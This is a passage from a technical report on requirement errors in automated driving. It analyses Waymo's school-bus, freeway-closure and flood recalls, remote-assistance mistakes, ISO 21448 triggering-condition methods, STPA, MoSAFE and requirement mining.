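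Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate was perhaps ten times the human rate. A proper comparison needs the number of times Waymo's cars encountered stopped buses, which NHTSA requested from the company in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident, and requested video together with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. With these, investigators could distinguish a faulty rule from faulty perception. NHTSA also asked what criteria the car or a remote assistant uses to decide that the car may proceed past a stopped bus. It sent the letter on 3 December, 40 days before a remote assistant's mistake caused a car to pass a bus in Austin.

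### The remote assistant's "No"

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it, but there was no crash.

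The NTSB has published only preliminary facts and has not yet determined the probable cause, although School Bus Fleet's headline attributes the incident to human error. The remote assistant gave a wrong answer, but the car's rules also allowed that one answer to send it past a bus it had correctly stopped for. The rules rely on the environment assumption that remote assistants answer correctly, much as Uber relied on an attentive operator in Tempe.

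A stricter rule could let the car go only if the assistant answered "No" and the car's cameras detected no flashing lights or stop arm. This rule would sometimes keep a car waiting behind a broken-down bus. Asking two assistants would help less than it seems, because both might see the same unclear video. If each is wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 times, but if poor video causes all the mistakes, the second assistant doesn't reduce the error rate.

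This incident shows that fixing the priority order was not enough to stop cars from passing buses, but it does not show that the hotfix had failed. The hotfix changed what the software did when it determined that the car was in the way, whereas here the car moved because of a mistaken answer. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo was working with the district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns, so the company may have been looking for perception problems too.

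### Checking whether the remedy worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It keeps the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

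Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same reply. Waymo's reply is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents could have happened mainly between November and March.

The weekly rate could also have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks. If ten incidents occurred in those nine weeks and fifteen in the next thirty school weeks, the rate would have fallen by more than half. That would still be a poor result for a fix meant to keep the cars stationary.

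Waymo's reply can also be quantified. The 12 citations issued while the faulty release was in wide use came to about 1.3 a week. The period from the end of March to early November had roughly 20 school weeks. By the 3/*n* bound used for the Cruise crash, 20 weeks without a citation put the rate below 0.15 a week, which would be a reduction of nearly 90%. But a citation requires someone to notice a violation and issue a ticket, so the calculation holds only if the chance that a violation led to a ticket did not fall.

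The query therefore has to distinguish at least three possibilities. The hotfix may not have corrected the priority order in every situation, a later release may have disturbed it again, or the cars may have passed buses for other reasons, as on 12 January. Waymo's description of the defect fits all three, since it covers any car that moves off before the signals end. The cause Waymo gave, a mistaken attempt to get out of the way, fits only the first two. The release that introduced the new priority order also changed other school bus behaviour, which makes the effect of the new order harder to isolate.

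### Closed freeway lanes, before and after a remedy

The freeway recall of June 2026 also involved priority orders. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again. A recall followed, which The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts as the company's sixth.

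Waymo told NHTSA that the software put too high a priority on avoiding "other freeway hazards" "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first cause is a requirement error and the second is a perception failure. This wording does not show how many of the 13 events involved each cause, although for the six in Phoenix Waymo mentions only the failure to recognise the zone.

The correct order is less simple here than for the school bus. A car should not enter a closed lane just to get away from a slow lorry, but it should do so if that is the only way to avoid hitting a stopped car. "Other freeway hazards" therefore has to be split into at least two rules, with the construction zone ranked between them:

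$$r_{\text{collision}} > r_{\text{zone}} > r_{\text{nuisance}}$$

The three numbers are the predicted impact speed in m/s, the metres driven inside the closed lane, and the seconds spent uncomfortably close to another vehicle. With a slow lorry ahead, staying in lane scores (0, 0, 5) and entering the closed lane scores (0, 200, 0). The first rule is tied, so the second decides and the car stays. With a stopped vehicle ahead that the car cannot brake for, staying scores (10, 0, 5), so the first rule decides and the car enters the closed lane. If the closed-lane rule came last, the car would drive in among the workers to get away from the lorry, and if it came first, the car would hit the stopped vehicle.

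Waymo's remedy improved how its cars recognized and prioritized construction zones. It also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one, which limits the harm if the car has already made a mistake. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and finished the updates by 29 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed recall 26E086 on 19 November.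 Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

The filings do not establish whether this is the same defect as in June. The behaviour is similar, but the June report gives two possible causes, whereas in November Waymo publicly described only "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it. The new recall also covers more cars, 4,488 instead of 3,871, and includes the sixth-generation system as well as the fifth. The June remedy may have missed some situations, or a later release may have brought the old behaviour back. Either way, the remedy did not keep the fleet out of closed lanes, even though it had reached every car in the first recall three months before the October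 incidents.

The attempt to overtake the police looks like another case of putting hazard avoidance ahead of a more important rule. This is only an inference from how the car moved. The car might equally have failed to recognise that the police were blocking the road on purpose.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

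Rivers describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. One possible explanation is that the car treated the order to stop as valid only while it could see the signal. With *h* for a visible signal to stop and *g* for a signal to go, and for a car that is already standing, the two candidate rules are

$$G\,(h \rightarrow v = 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G\big(h \rightarrow (v = 0)\;U\;g\big)$$

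Under the first rule, the car may set off as soon as a passing lorry hides the officer, while under the second it waits until the officer waves it on. Waymo has not published its rule, so the car may have had the right one and failed to follow it.

The second rule can keep a car stopped indefinitely, for example if the officer leaves without signalling. Engineers would have to add another way to release the car, such as confirmation from a remote assistant, and the 12 January incident shows how that can go wrong. The school bus rule is easier in this respect because the bus signals the end of the stop.

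### Narrowing the operating domain

The flood recall began with a single event on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Since the software had detected the danger, the main fault was probably in its response. A requirement to slow down for water of unknown depth is too weak on a fast road, where stopping is the only safe option. Waymo describes the behaviour but not the rule behind it, so the rule may have required a stop that the software failed to carry out.

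Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This was still an interim remedy when Waymo filed the recall on 6 May. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, Waymo strengthened the environment assumption and left the specification unchanged. It tried to keep its cars away from floodwater but did not change how they respond to it. This approach is quick and needs no new driving software, but it works only as well as Waymo can predict where the water will be. If a water main burst on a dry day, a car that reached the water would respond as before.

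The freeway suspensions are a stricter version of the same remedy. A car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so there is little to predict. But the company also gives up every freeway trip, including those that would have gone well. Waymo chose to keep driving near school buses, although Koopman lists several ways to reduce the risk, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

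Some conditions change over too wide an area for fleet monitoring and recalls to help in time. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* briefly reports that Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because they could not cope without working traffic signals. The article does not identify the rule the cars were following, so this is only a possible case of requirement error.

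Such a failure could happen under a hypothetical rule that requires a car to get confirmation from a remote assistant before it crosses a junction where the traffic lights are out. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 50 assistants can handle 100 requests a minute, which is plenty when one set of lights fails. In a citywide power cut, 800 cars that each meet a dead signal every four minutes would send 200 requests a minute. The queue would grow by 100 requests a minute, and cars would block junctions while they waited. The rule is sensible for each car, but it assumes that few cars need help at once, and testing one car at a time would not reveal that assumption.

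### The injury-crash record

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. These are Waymo's own analyses, but the mileage is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain such a big difference in injury crashes.

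A fleet can have a good injury record even if its requirements contain serious errors. Suppose 25 cars wrongly passed school buses in the 16 million miles before Waymo finished installing its hotfix, and that one such pass in 1,000 injures a child. The expected rate would be one injury per 640 million miles, more than twice the distance in Waymo's whole analysis. It would take years to find an error like that from injury statistics, but the cameras on Austin's school buses revealed it within weeks.

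The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, before the release that made them pass school buses. Koopman argues that if this behaviour was new that autumn, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. A fleet's past record is still evidence about a new release, because most of the system stays the same, but it is weakest for the parts the developers have just changed.

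One of the federal inquiries concerns a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a crash report under the Standing General Order as the reason for the inquiry. No published finding attributes the crash to a requirement error.

The injury record matters more when a company is deciding whether to keep its cars on the road while it works on a fix. A commenter on Koopman's article asked whether worse behaviour in a few rare situations might be acceptable if there were far fewer deaths and injuries overall. If Waymo had withdrawn its cars, some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass school buses illegally. But Austin had asked for a pause only at pick-up and drop-off times. Judging that request would require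 comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers during those hours, on both crashes and illegal passing of school buses.

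## Searching for triggering conditions under ISO 21448

Waymo learned of its school bus and flood defects only after its cars had behaved incorrectly on public roads. Developers can also search for such defects by analysis before release, and ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, describes how. The standard covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, a field known as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

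### Insufficiencies and their triggers

ISO 21448 traces these hazards to functional insufficiencies. Conrad and Schildbach (2024) describe two kinds in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for, such as an incomplete rule for following distance or an omitted road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a slow computer or a radar with a short range.

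A radar's short range is a performance insufficiency only if the specification required a longer range. If the radar meets its specification, the error is in the requirement.

An insufficiency does no harm until a circumstance in the driving scenario activates it. ISO 21448 calls that circumstance a triggering condition. In an example from Conrad and Schildbach, a car's radar has a field of view that is wide enough for straight roads but too narrow for bends. On a bend, the radar detects a slower car ahead too late, and the cars collide. The narrow field of view is the insufficiency, and the slower car on the bend is the triggering condition.

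ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Before release, developers should use analysis and exploratory testing to find unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design to make the known ones safe enough. After release, they continue the search through monitoring. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, note that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A developer could therefore find hundreds of rare hazards while most of the risk remains in one common scenario.

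### A motorway planner, step by step

Conrad and Schildbach applied the standard to a generic trajectory planner, the software that decides where a car will go in the next few seconds. It uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds, it predicts the car's movement over the next six seconds and searches for the best controls, rewarding progress and penalising straying from the lane centre or coming close to obstacles. Fixed constraints rule out collisions. The operational design domain was the German motorway network, at up to 130 km/h.

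Analysts start from hazardous behaviour, in this case leaving the lane or hitting something, and look for insufficiencies that could cause it. One candidate is that the plan covers only six seconds, which may be too short for the car to stop. The triggering condition is a stationary obstacle just beyond the end of the plan, such as the tail of a traffic jam, with no free lane to move into.

The original domain included roads so slippery that a car could brake at only about 1.5 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car needs 435 m to stop, but its six-second plan covers only 217 m. If it starts to brake when the traffic jam comes within that range, it hits the last car at about 92 km/h.

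Developers then estimate exposure, meaning how often the dangerous situation arises. Conrad and Schildbach did not make this estimate, which is easy to get wrong when one condition makes another more likely. Suppose a car meets the tail of a jam once every 1,000 km and does 2% of its driving on slippery roads. Multiplying these figures gives one jam on a slippery road per 50,000 km. But slippery roads cause crashes, which cause jams. If the car meets a jam every 200 km on slippery roads, the correct figure is one per 10,000 km. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this kind of dependence.

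The next step is to change the requirement. Conrad and Schildbach limited the car's speed so that it can always stop within the six seconds of its plan:

$$v_{\max} = 6\,\text{s} \times a$$

where *a* is the braking that the road allows. At 1.5 m/s², the limit is 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The car then stops in 27 m, half of the 54 m it would cover in six seconds at that speed. They also raised the minimum friction and the minimum air temperature, the latter from −20 °C to +4 °C, to keep the car off ice and snow.

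Finally, the developers test the changed design, because a fix can create a new problem. For example, Conrad and Schildbach kept the first 200 milliseconds of each plan fixed so that the planner and the controller that carries out its plans would not work against each other and make the car oscillate. As a result, at 130 km/h, the car travels up to 7 m further before it reacts to a sudden obstacle. They judged this acceptable because human drivers usually take 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react, but they left extensive simulation to future work.

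In total, they listed 14 insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions. The table shows six more of the pairs.

| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam in which drivers must open a path for ambulances | Planner cannot form the path | New driving mode for this case |
| Obstacle the car can avoid only by straddling two lanes | Planner allows only full lane changes | Mode that relaxes the lane rule but keeps the collision rule |
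| Faster car cuts in ahead | No plan satisfies the minimum gap | Temporarily relax the gap for a faster car |
| Car following too closely | Planner ignores cars behind it in its lane | Penalise hard braking and consider the gap behind |
| Large animal on the road | Planner finds no safe plan, or none in time | Drive only where there is a game fence |
| None known | Solver finds no plan although one may exist | Backup planner with a different solver |

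The first four look like requirement errors. The missing ambulance path resembles the problem with the robotaxis that blocked fire crews in San Francisco, except that Conrad and Schildbach found it without obstructing anyone. The lane rule needed a priority order that puts avoiding collisions first. The planner ignored cars behind it because their drivers are legally responsible for keeping their distance, but that does not prevent a crash when the planner brakes suddenly.

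The last row shows that engineers can sometimes guard against an insufficiency without knowing what triggers it. The backup planner runs all the time on a separate computer and can take over whenever the main planner fails to find a plan.

Several of the changes rely on other parts of the car to solve the problem. The planner can form a path for ambulances only if other software detects the jam and requests the new mode. Conrad and Schildbach also assumed that the planner receives an accurate map, a complete list of nearby objects and reliable predictions of their movements. A planner that passes this analysis could still have hit Herzberg in Tempe, where the predictions were wrong.

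### Starting from a list of conditions

ISO 21448 allows several search methods. In one, called inductive analysis, analysts go through a list of conditions and consider what each would do to the system. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, did this for the emergency brake of a test robot. They built a database that branches from broad categories, such as weather, to specific conditions, such as heavy snow. They then added one condition at a time to a simple scene in which the robot drives along a dry road towards a stationary object.

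The robot brakes when the object is closer than the RSS distance, which at 50 km/h is 40 m if the robot can brake at 5 m/s². Expósito Jiménez and colleagues found that heavy rain could make the braking distance longer than this. At 3 m/s², for example, the robot needs 57 m. They propose lowering the deceleration assumed in the formula when it rains. They put the hazard in the second-highest of four severity classes and the lowest of four exposure classes.

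Working through a list of known triggering conditions is quick and can reveal a wrong number in a requirement, but the results depend on the list. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, argue that starting from known conditions hardly helps to find new ones. Adding one condition at a time also misses hazards that need two at once.

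Combinations of conditions quickly become too numerous to test them all. Conrad and Schildbach suggest simulating only pairs of extreme values, such as the strongest permitted wind on the most steeply banked road. With 20 quantities that each have a high and a low extreme, there are 760 such pairs but about a million combinations of all 20. Testing only pairs could miss a hazard that arises only when three extremes occur together.

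*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses language models to extend the search. One model writes scenarios based on the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, and a second model criticises them. A simulator runs the revised scenarios, and the program then varies the most revealing ones or tries something new. Hodge and colleagues report that this finds more hazards than baseline methods of generating scenarios, and it runs on a laptop.

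### Starting from the harm

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, works in the opposite direction. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing which parts of the system send commands to which others, and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short, and then work out what could cause each failure. An analyst who asked what would happen if the brake command in Uber's software came too late should have found the one-second delay.

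Graubohm and colleagues tried STPA on a driverless car, considering only the hazard of coming too close to a pedestrian. They listed two hazardous behaviours, failing to stop for a pedestrian in the car's lane and swerving out of the lane towards one. From these they derived 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that concerned human teleoperators, and the other 12 led to 103 scenarios. After removing scenarios caused by broken hardware or communication links, they connected the remaining 55 to 18 example triggering conditions. Some conditions, such as low sun, can contribute to many different failures, and one condition was linked to more than 40 scenarios.

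STPA relies on analysts to identify the hazards at the start. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if analysts forget a hazardous behaviour, they will also miss everything that follows from it. In the Cruise crash later that year, the car stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then set off again with her underneath, which fits neither of the two hazardous behaviours in their study. They chose a small example to test the method, so the omission isn't a mistake, but a full analysis could have the same gap.

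### Working backwards with MoSAFE

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) proposes a more mathematical method called MoSAFE. It begins by checking the intended driving rule on a simple model of the car and the road, which can reveal an error in the requirement. For instance, the rule about slowing down within 20 m of a pedestrian would fail this check.

If the rule passes, the analysts ask which departures from it would cause a crash, then work backwards through the software to find the errors that would produce those departures. To do this, they use the weakest precondition of an outcome, which is the full set of inputs that guarantee it. For example, if a program adds 3 to its input, the weakest precondition for an output above 10 is an input above 7.

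The same reasoning works for a chain of driving software. Suppose a tracking program keeps an obstacle through two missed camera frames and drops it at the third consecutive miss. The car brakes only while the tracker has the obstacle, and it crashes if it loses five frames of braking in total. A run of *n* misses, where *n* is greater than two, loses *n* − 2 frames of braking. One run of seven misses causes a crash, but two runs of four lose four frames in total, and seven isolated misses lose none. The weakest precondition for a crash is that *n* − 2, summed over all runs longer than two, is at least five.

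With realistic software, such conditions soon become unmanageable, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace them with simpler ones that err on the safe side. In the tracker example, the simpler condition could be "at least five misses". It includes many harmless patterns, but no pattern with fewer misses can cause a crash.

In one worked example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, and its detector examines the road ten times a second. According to the example's calculations, fewer than 19 missed detections in 150 frames cannot cause a collision. The requirement therefore limits how often the detector may miss 19 or more frames, which is more useful than limiting its average miss rate. A detector that misses 5% of frames independently at random reaches 19 misses in about one approach in 5,000. If it instead misses every frame in 5% of approaches and none in the rest, its average is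 the same, but it reaches 19 misses in one approach in 20.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method with a complete driving program in a detailed simulator. With that program's settings, they predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be harmless. The simulated car never crashed in 100 runs with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because in their model the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it loses sight of the obstacle.

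They also dispute the standard's requirement to find triggering conditions. A neural network may miss an object because of its background, or because of image noise that nobody can describe in words. They argue that developers can instead divide driving conditions into classes, such as types of vehicle and weather, and measure how often the dangerous error pattern occurs in each. This makes sense for a performance insufficiency in a neural network, but it helps less with a missing rule, because the detector may work perfectly while the car does the wrong thing.

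### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448 requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers may have to reassess the risk if monitoring reveals a new hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition, or if an assumption changes, for example because of a new traffic law. A recorder in the car can capture situations in which the system made an emergency manoeuvre, the driver took over unexpectedly or the car went to a minimal risk condition.

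Graubohm and colleagues cite an example from the standard in which an emergency brake reacts to a road sign because the software misclassifies it. If a recorder saved such an event, engineers could replay the log and vary the sign's size, position and lighting in simulation to see which of these affect the braking, and so describe the triggering condition. They could then search the fleet's data for similar signs to estimate how often cars encounter them and how often the cars brake in response, before changing the software and testing it again.

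How broadly to describe a triggering condition is a matter of judgement. If the engineers define it as one particular road sign, they will miss the next one like it, but "road signs" would be too broad to be useful. Waymo faced the same choice when it defined the condition for keeping its cars away as flooding on faster roads.

A recorder like this is poorly suited to finding requirement errors. A driverless car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus makes no emergency manoeuvre, has no driver to take over and does not go to a minimal risk condition. Engineers would need a separate check, such as a search for every moment when the car moved near an extended stop arm.

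Monitoring is about to become part of international vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. It passed identical rules under two international agreements, and an official expected them to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). One set, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

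The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the automated driving system, and to continuously monitor and report how it performs on the road (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to a report of the forum's March session published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these elements than on pass/fail tests. They therefore rely heavily on monitoring, which will reveal requirement errors only if it detects events that involve neither a crash nor a malfunction.

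The working group behind the rules already plans further changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists in-service monitoring and reporting among the items that need amendment or improvement. Remote assistance is on a separate list of subjects that the original rules do not address. In January 2026, a Waymo car drove past a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

### No list is complete

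Developers cannot prove that they have found every triggering condition, since the ones they missed are not on their list. None of these desk studies compares its list with fleet records, so they do not show how many conditions fleets reveal that desk analysis missed. Conrad and Schildbach did not use the standard's method of learning from field experience, and the scenarios that Fu and colleagues found in test videos concern other systems.

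Listing a triggering condition does not ensure that a system will handle it safely. Conrad and Schildbach's 2024 list includes motorway closures, which they left for later simulation. In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo has not published its own list, but it had probably considered closures, because they are such an obvious condition. If so, the error was in how the company judged or handled them.

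ISO 21448 addresses incompleteness statistically. Developers may leave some hazards unidentified if they show with sufficient confidence that the total risk from those hazards is acceptable. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 hazardous events, and engineers trace each to a triggering condition. If 30 of those conditions occurred only once, the Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next event has a new triggering condition at about 30 in 1,000, or 3%. This estimate holds only while the software and the traffic stay much the same.

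Such estimates need data that represent ordinary driving. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can provide enough. They plan to convert each recorded drive into a sequence of manoeuvres, such as "changes lane" or "brakes", with a fitted curve for each movement. Cars could then transmit these compact descriptions, and analysts would use them to calculate how often each scenario occurs. In 2024 this was still a research plan, and the best way to represent the combined probabilities was an open question.

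Engineers may have good statistics on hazardous events and still not know what to fix. If there are 1,000 unknown triggering conditions and each causes one hazardous event per 100 million miles, together they cause one per 100,000 miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about 20 such events a week, so the company would soon notice the problem. But almost every event would have a different cause, and fixing one cause would remove only a thousandth of the risk. Broad measures such as lower speeds or a backup planner make more sense, because they can reduce the risk from conditions that nobody has identified.

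The statistics also depend on what counts as a hazardous event. If a company counts only violations of its own requirements, errors in those requirements never appear in the total, however many miles the fleet drives. So the company also needs an outside measure, such as injuries or traffic citations.

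## Mining requirements from recorded behaviour

Requirement mining starts from what a system has done, rather than from triggering conditions that engineers have imagined. A program reads recorded or simulated runs and works out a formal requirement that all of them satisfy. Engineers can then compare this requirement with the one they wrote. If the two differ, either the system or the written requirement should be re-examined.

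Mining also helps where nobody has written a precise requirement. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) note in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* that industrial requirements are often as vague as "better fuel-efficiency", and that old control code may be hard for anyone but its original developers to follow. Their team, which included a Toyota researcher, built the mining method that much of the later work extends.

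### Fitting a formula to the runs

The engineer supplies a template, which is a signal temporal logic formula with some of its numbers left open. For example, the template "the gap to the car ahead never falls below *p* metres" is

$$G\,(d \ge p)$$

where *d* is the gap. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Find the strictest value of *p* that every run so far satisfies.
2. Search for a new run that breaks the formula with that value.
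3. If the search finds one, add it to the collection and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the smallest gaps in the first three simulated runs are 12, 9 and 14 m. The strictest value they all satisfy is *p* = 9. The search then varies the conditions, such as how hard the car ahead brakes, to find runs with lower robustness, which for this formula is the smallest gap minus *p*. A run with a smallest gap of 9.5 m scores 0.5, so it is closer to a violation than one that scores 5. The search then finds a run with a smallest gap of 6 m, which scores −3. The program lowers *p* to 6, and if it finds no smaller gap, it returns "the gap never falls below 6 m".

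The program looks for the strictest value because a loose one would be true but useless. Jin and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car never exceed the speed of light.

In this example the program can read off the smallest gap. With more complicated templates, it has to try values and check each one against the runs. Binary search makes this fast if the template is monotonic, meaning that raising the parameter can only make the formula harder to satisfy, or can only make it easier. If the runs satisfy the gap formula at 5 m, they satisfy it at every smaller value, and if they fail at 10 m, they fail at every larger one. The program can then test 7.5 m, discard half the range and repeat. Finding a value between 0 and 100 m to the nearest 10 cm takes about 10 tests instead of up to 1,000. With two parameters, a full grid would need a million tests, while a binary search on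 one parameter at a time needs about 20.

Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every template whether it is monotonic. However, an automated solver was able to decide this for the templates they used on a simulated automatic transmission.

A template with several parameters usually has no single strictest set of values. In the transmission model, one template related the time a car takes to reach 100 mph to the engine speed it needs. When the program fitted the time first, it found that the car needs at least 12.2 seconds, but fitting the engine speed first showed that the car can stay below about 3,280 rpm if it takes 50 seconds. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, 2015) instead maps the whole trade-off curve, so the engineer can choose a point on it.

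### When the mined and written requirements disagree

Suppose the written requirement in the gap example is a minimum of 8 m, but the mined value is 6 m. Either the car drives too close or the requirement is wrong, and engineers have to look at the run that produced the 6 m value to find out which.

One way to judge the run is to apply the RSS distance formula with the earlier example's response time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. If both cars were travelling at 2 m/s, they needed a gap of only 2.7 m, so the car was safe and a fixed gap of 8 m is too strict at that speed. If both were travelling at 10 m/s, they needed 15.7 m, so the car was much too close, and even the 8 m in the written requirement would have been too short.

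If the search had found no gap below 10 m, the car would have comfortably met the written requirement of 8 m, and nobody would have had a reason to question it, even if the car needed 15.7 m. Comparing the smallest gap found with the written requirement therefore exposes a requirement error only if the system's behaviour differs from the requirement.

The main objection to mining is that it shows what a system does, not what it should do. The method's developers, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, raise a version of this objection in a slide presentation, *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, where they ask whether engineers aren't supposed to check a design against its requirements. They answer that design does not always proceed in that order, and that engineers may still have to identify the requirements for a controller's performance. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods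 to Automotive Control Systems* describes mined formulas as "de facto" specifications, which an engineer then refines into requirements.

That answer is reasonable as long as the engineer refines the mined requirements, but the engineer may be tempted to copy the mined value instead. Hoxha and colleagues remark that when a system fails its specification, engineers often cannot change the design and should update the guarantee. That may be acceptable for a gearbox's performance figures, but changing a required following distance from 8 m to 6 m would remove the violation from the records without making anyone safer.

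Mined formulas are less risky as a baseline for later versions, a use that Jin and colleagues also propose. Waymo's August 2025 release drove on past stopped school buses in a way that its earlier software did not. A program might have mined the formula "once the car has stopped for a school bus, it stays stopped until the signals end" from the earlier software. The new release would have broken this formula in any simulation of that situation. The engineers would still have had to decide which version was right, but they would have known that the behaviour had changed.

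### What the engine study found

Jin and colleagues tried their method on an industrial model of an experimental controller for the air supply of a diesel engine. The model had more than 4,000 blocks. Its inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed, and its output was the pressure in the intake manifold.

The first requirement mined was an upper limit on the pressure that follows a sudden change in fuel injection. The search found simulations that exceeded the first seven candidate limits, but none that exceeded the eighth. This took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. The pressure values are a trade secret.

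They then mined how quickly the pressure settles close to its target. After four rounds, the mined settling time had moved almost to the end of the simulation, and the error was still larger than the designers allowed. The search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The designers confirmed this was a real bug, and the team traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table.

The error was in the controller, not in a requirement. The study is still good evidence that mining can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for, because the engineers did not have to specify the oscillation's size or frequency in advance.

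For the transmission model, the result depended heavily on the search tool. Jin and colleagues used two tools to mine the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear. The program stopped at 1.79 seconds after 130 simulations with one tool, and reached about 0.1 seconds after 1,015 simulations with the other. The first result was more than 15 times too long, although the program had found nothing to contradict it. Jin and colleagues suspect that the first tool did worse because they could not describe the inputs to it in the same way.

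In the gap example, a search could likewise miss the 6 m run and return 9 m, so the car would appear to meet its 8 m requirement. Hoxha and colleagues state that, for systems this complex, their method can guarantee that a value fails but never that it holds.

Better searches reduce the problem. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Sabato and Kong, 2016) uses a statistical model to predict the robustness of untried inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then simulates the most promising input. On a mathematical test function and a transmission model, this method outperformed other methods by 30% to 40% on average.

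### Mining environment assumptions

In Jackson and Zave's terms, Jin and colleagues take a system and a range of inputs and infer a requirement R that seems to hold. One can also fix R and ask what the environment must be like for the system to meet it.

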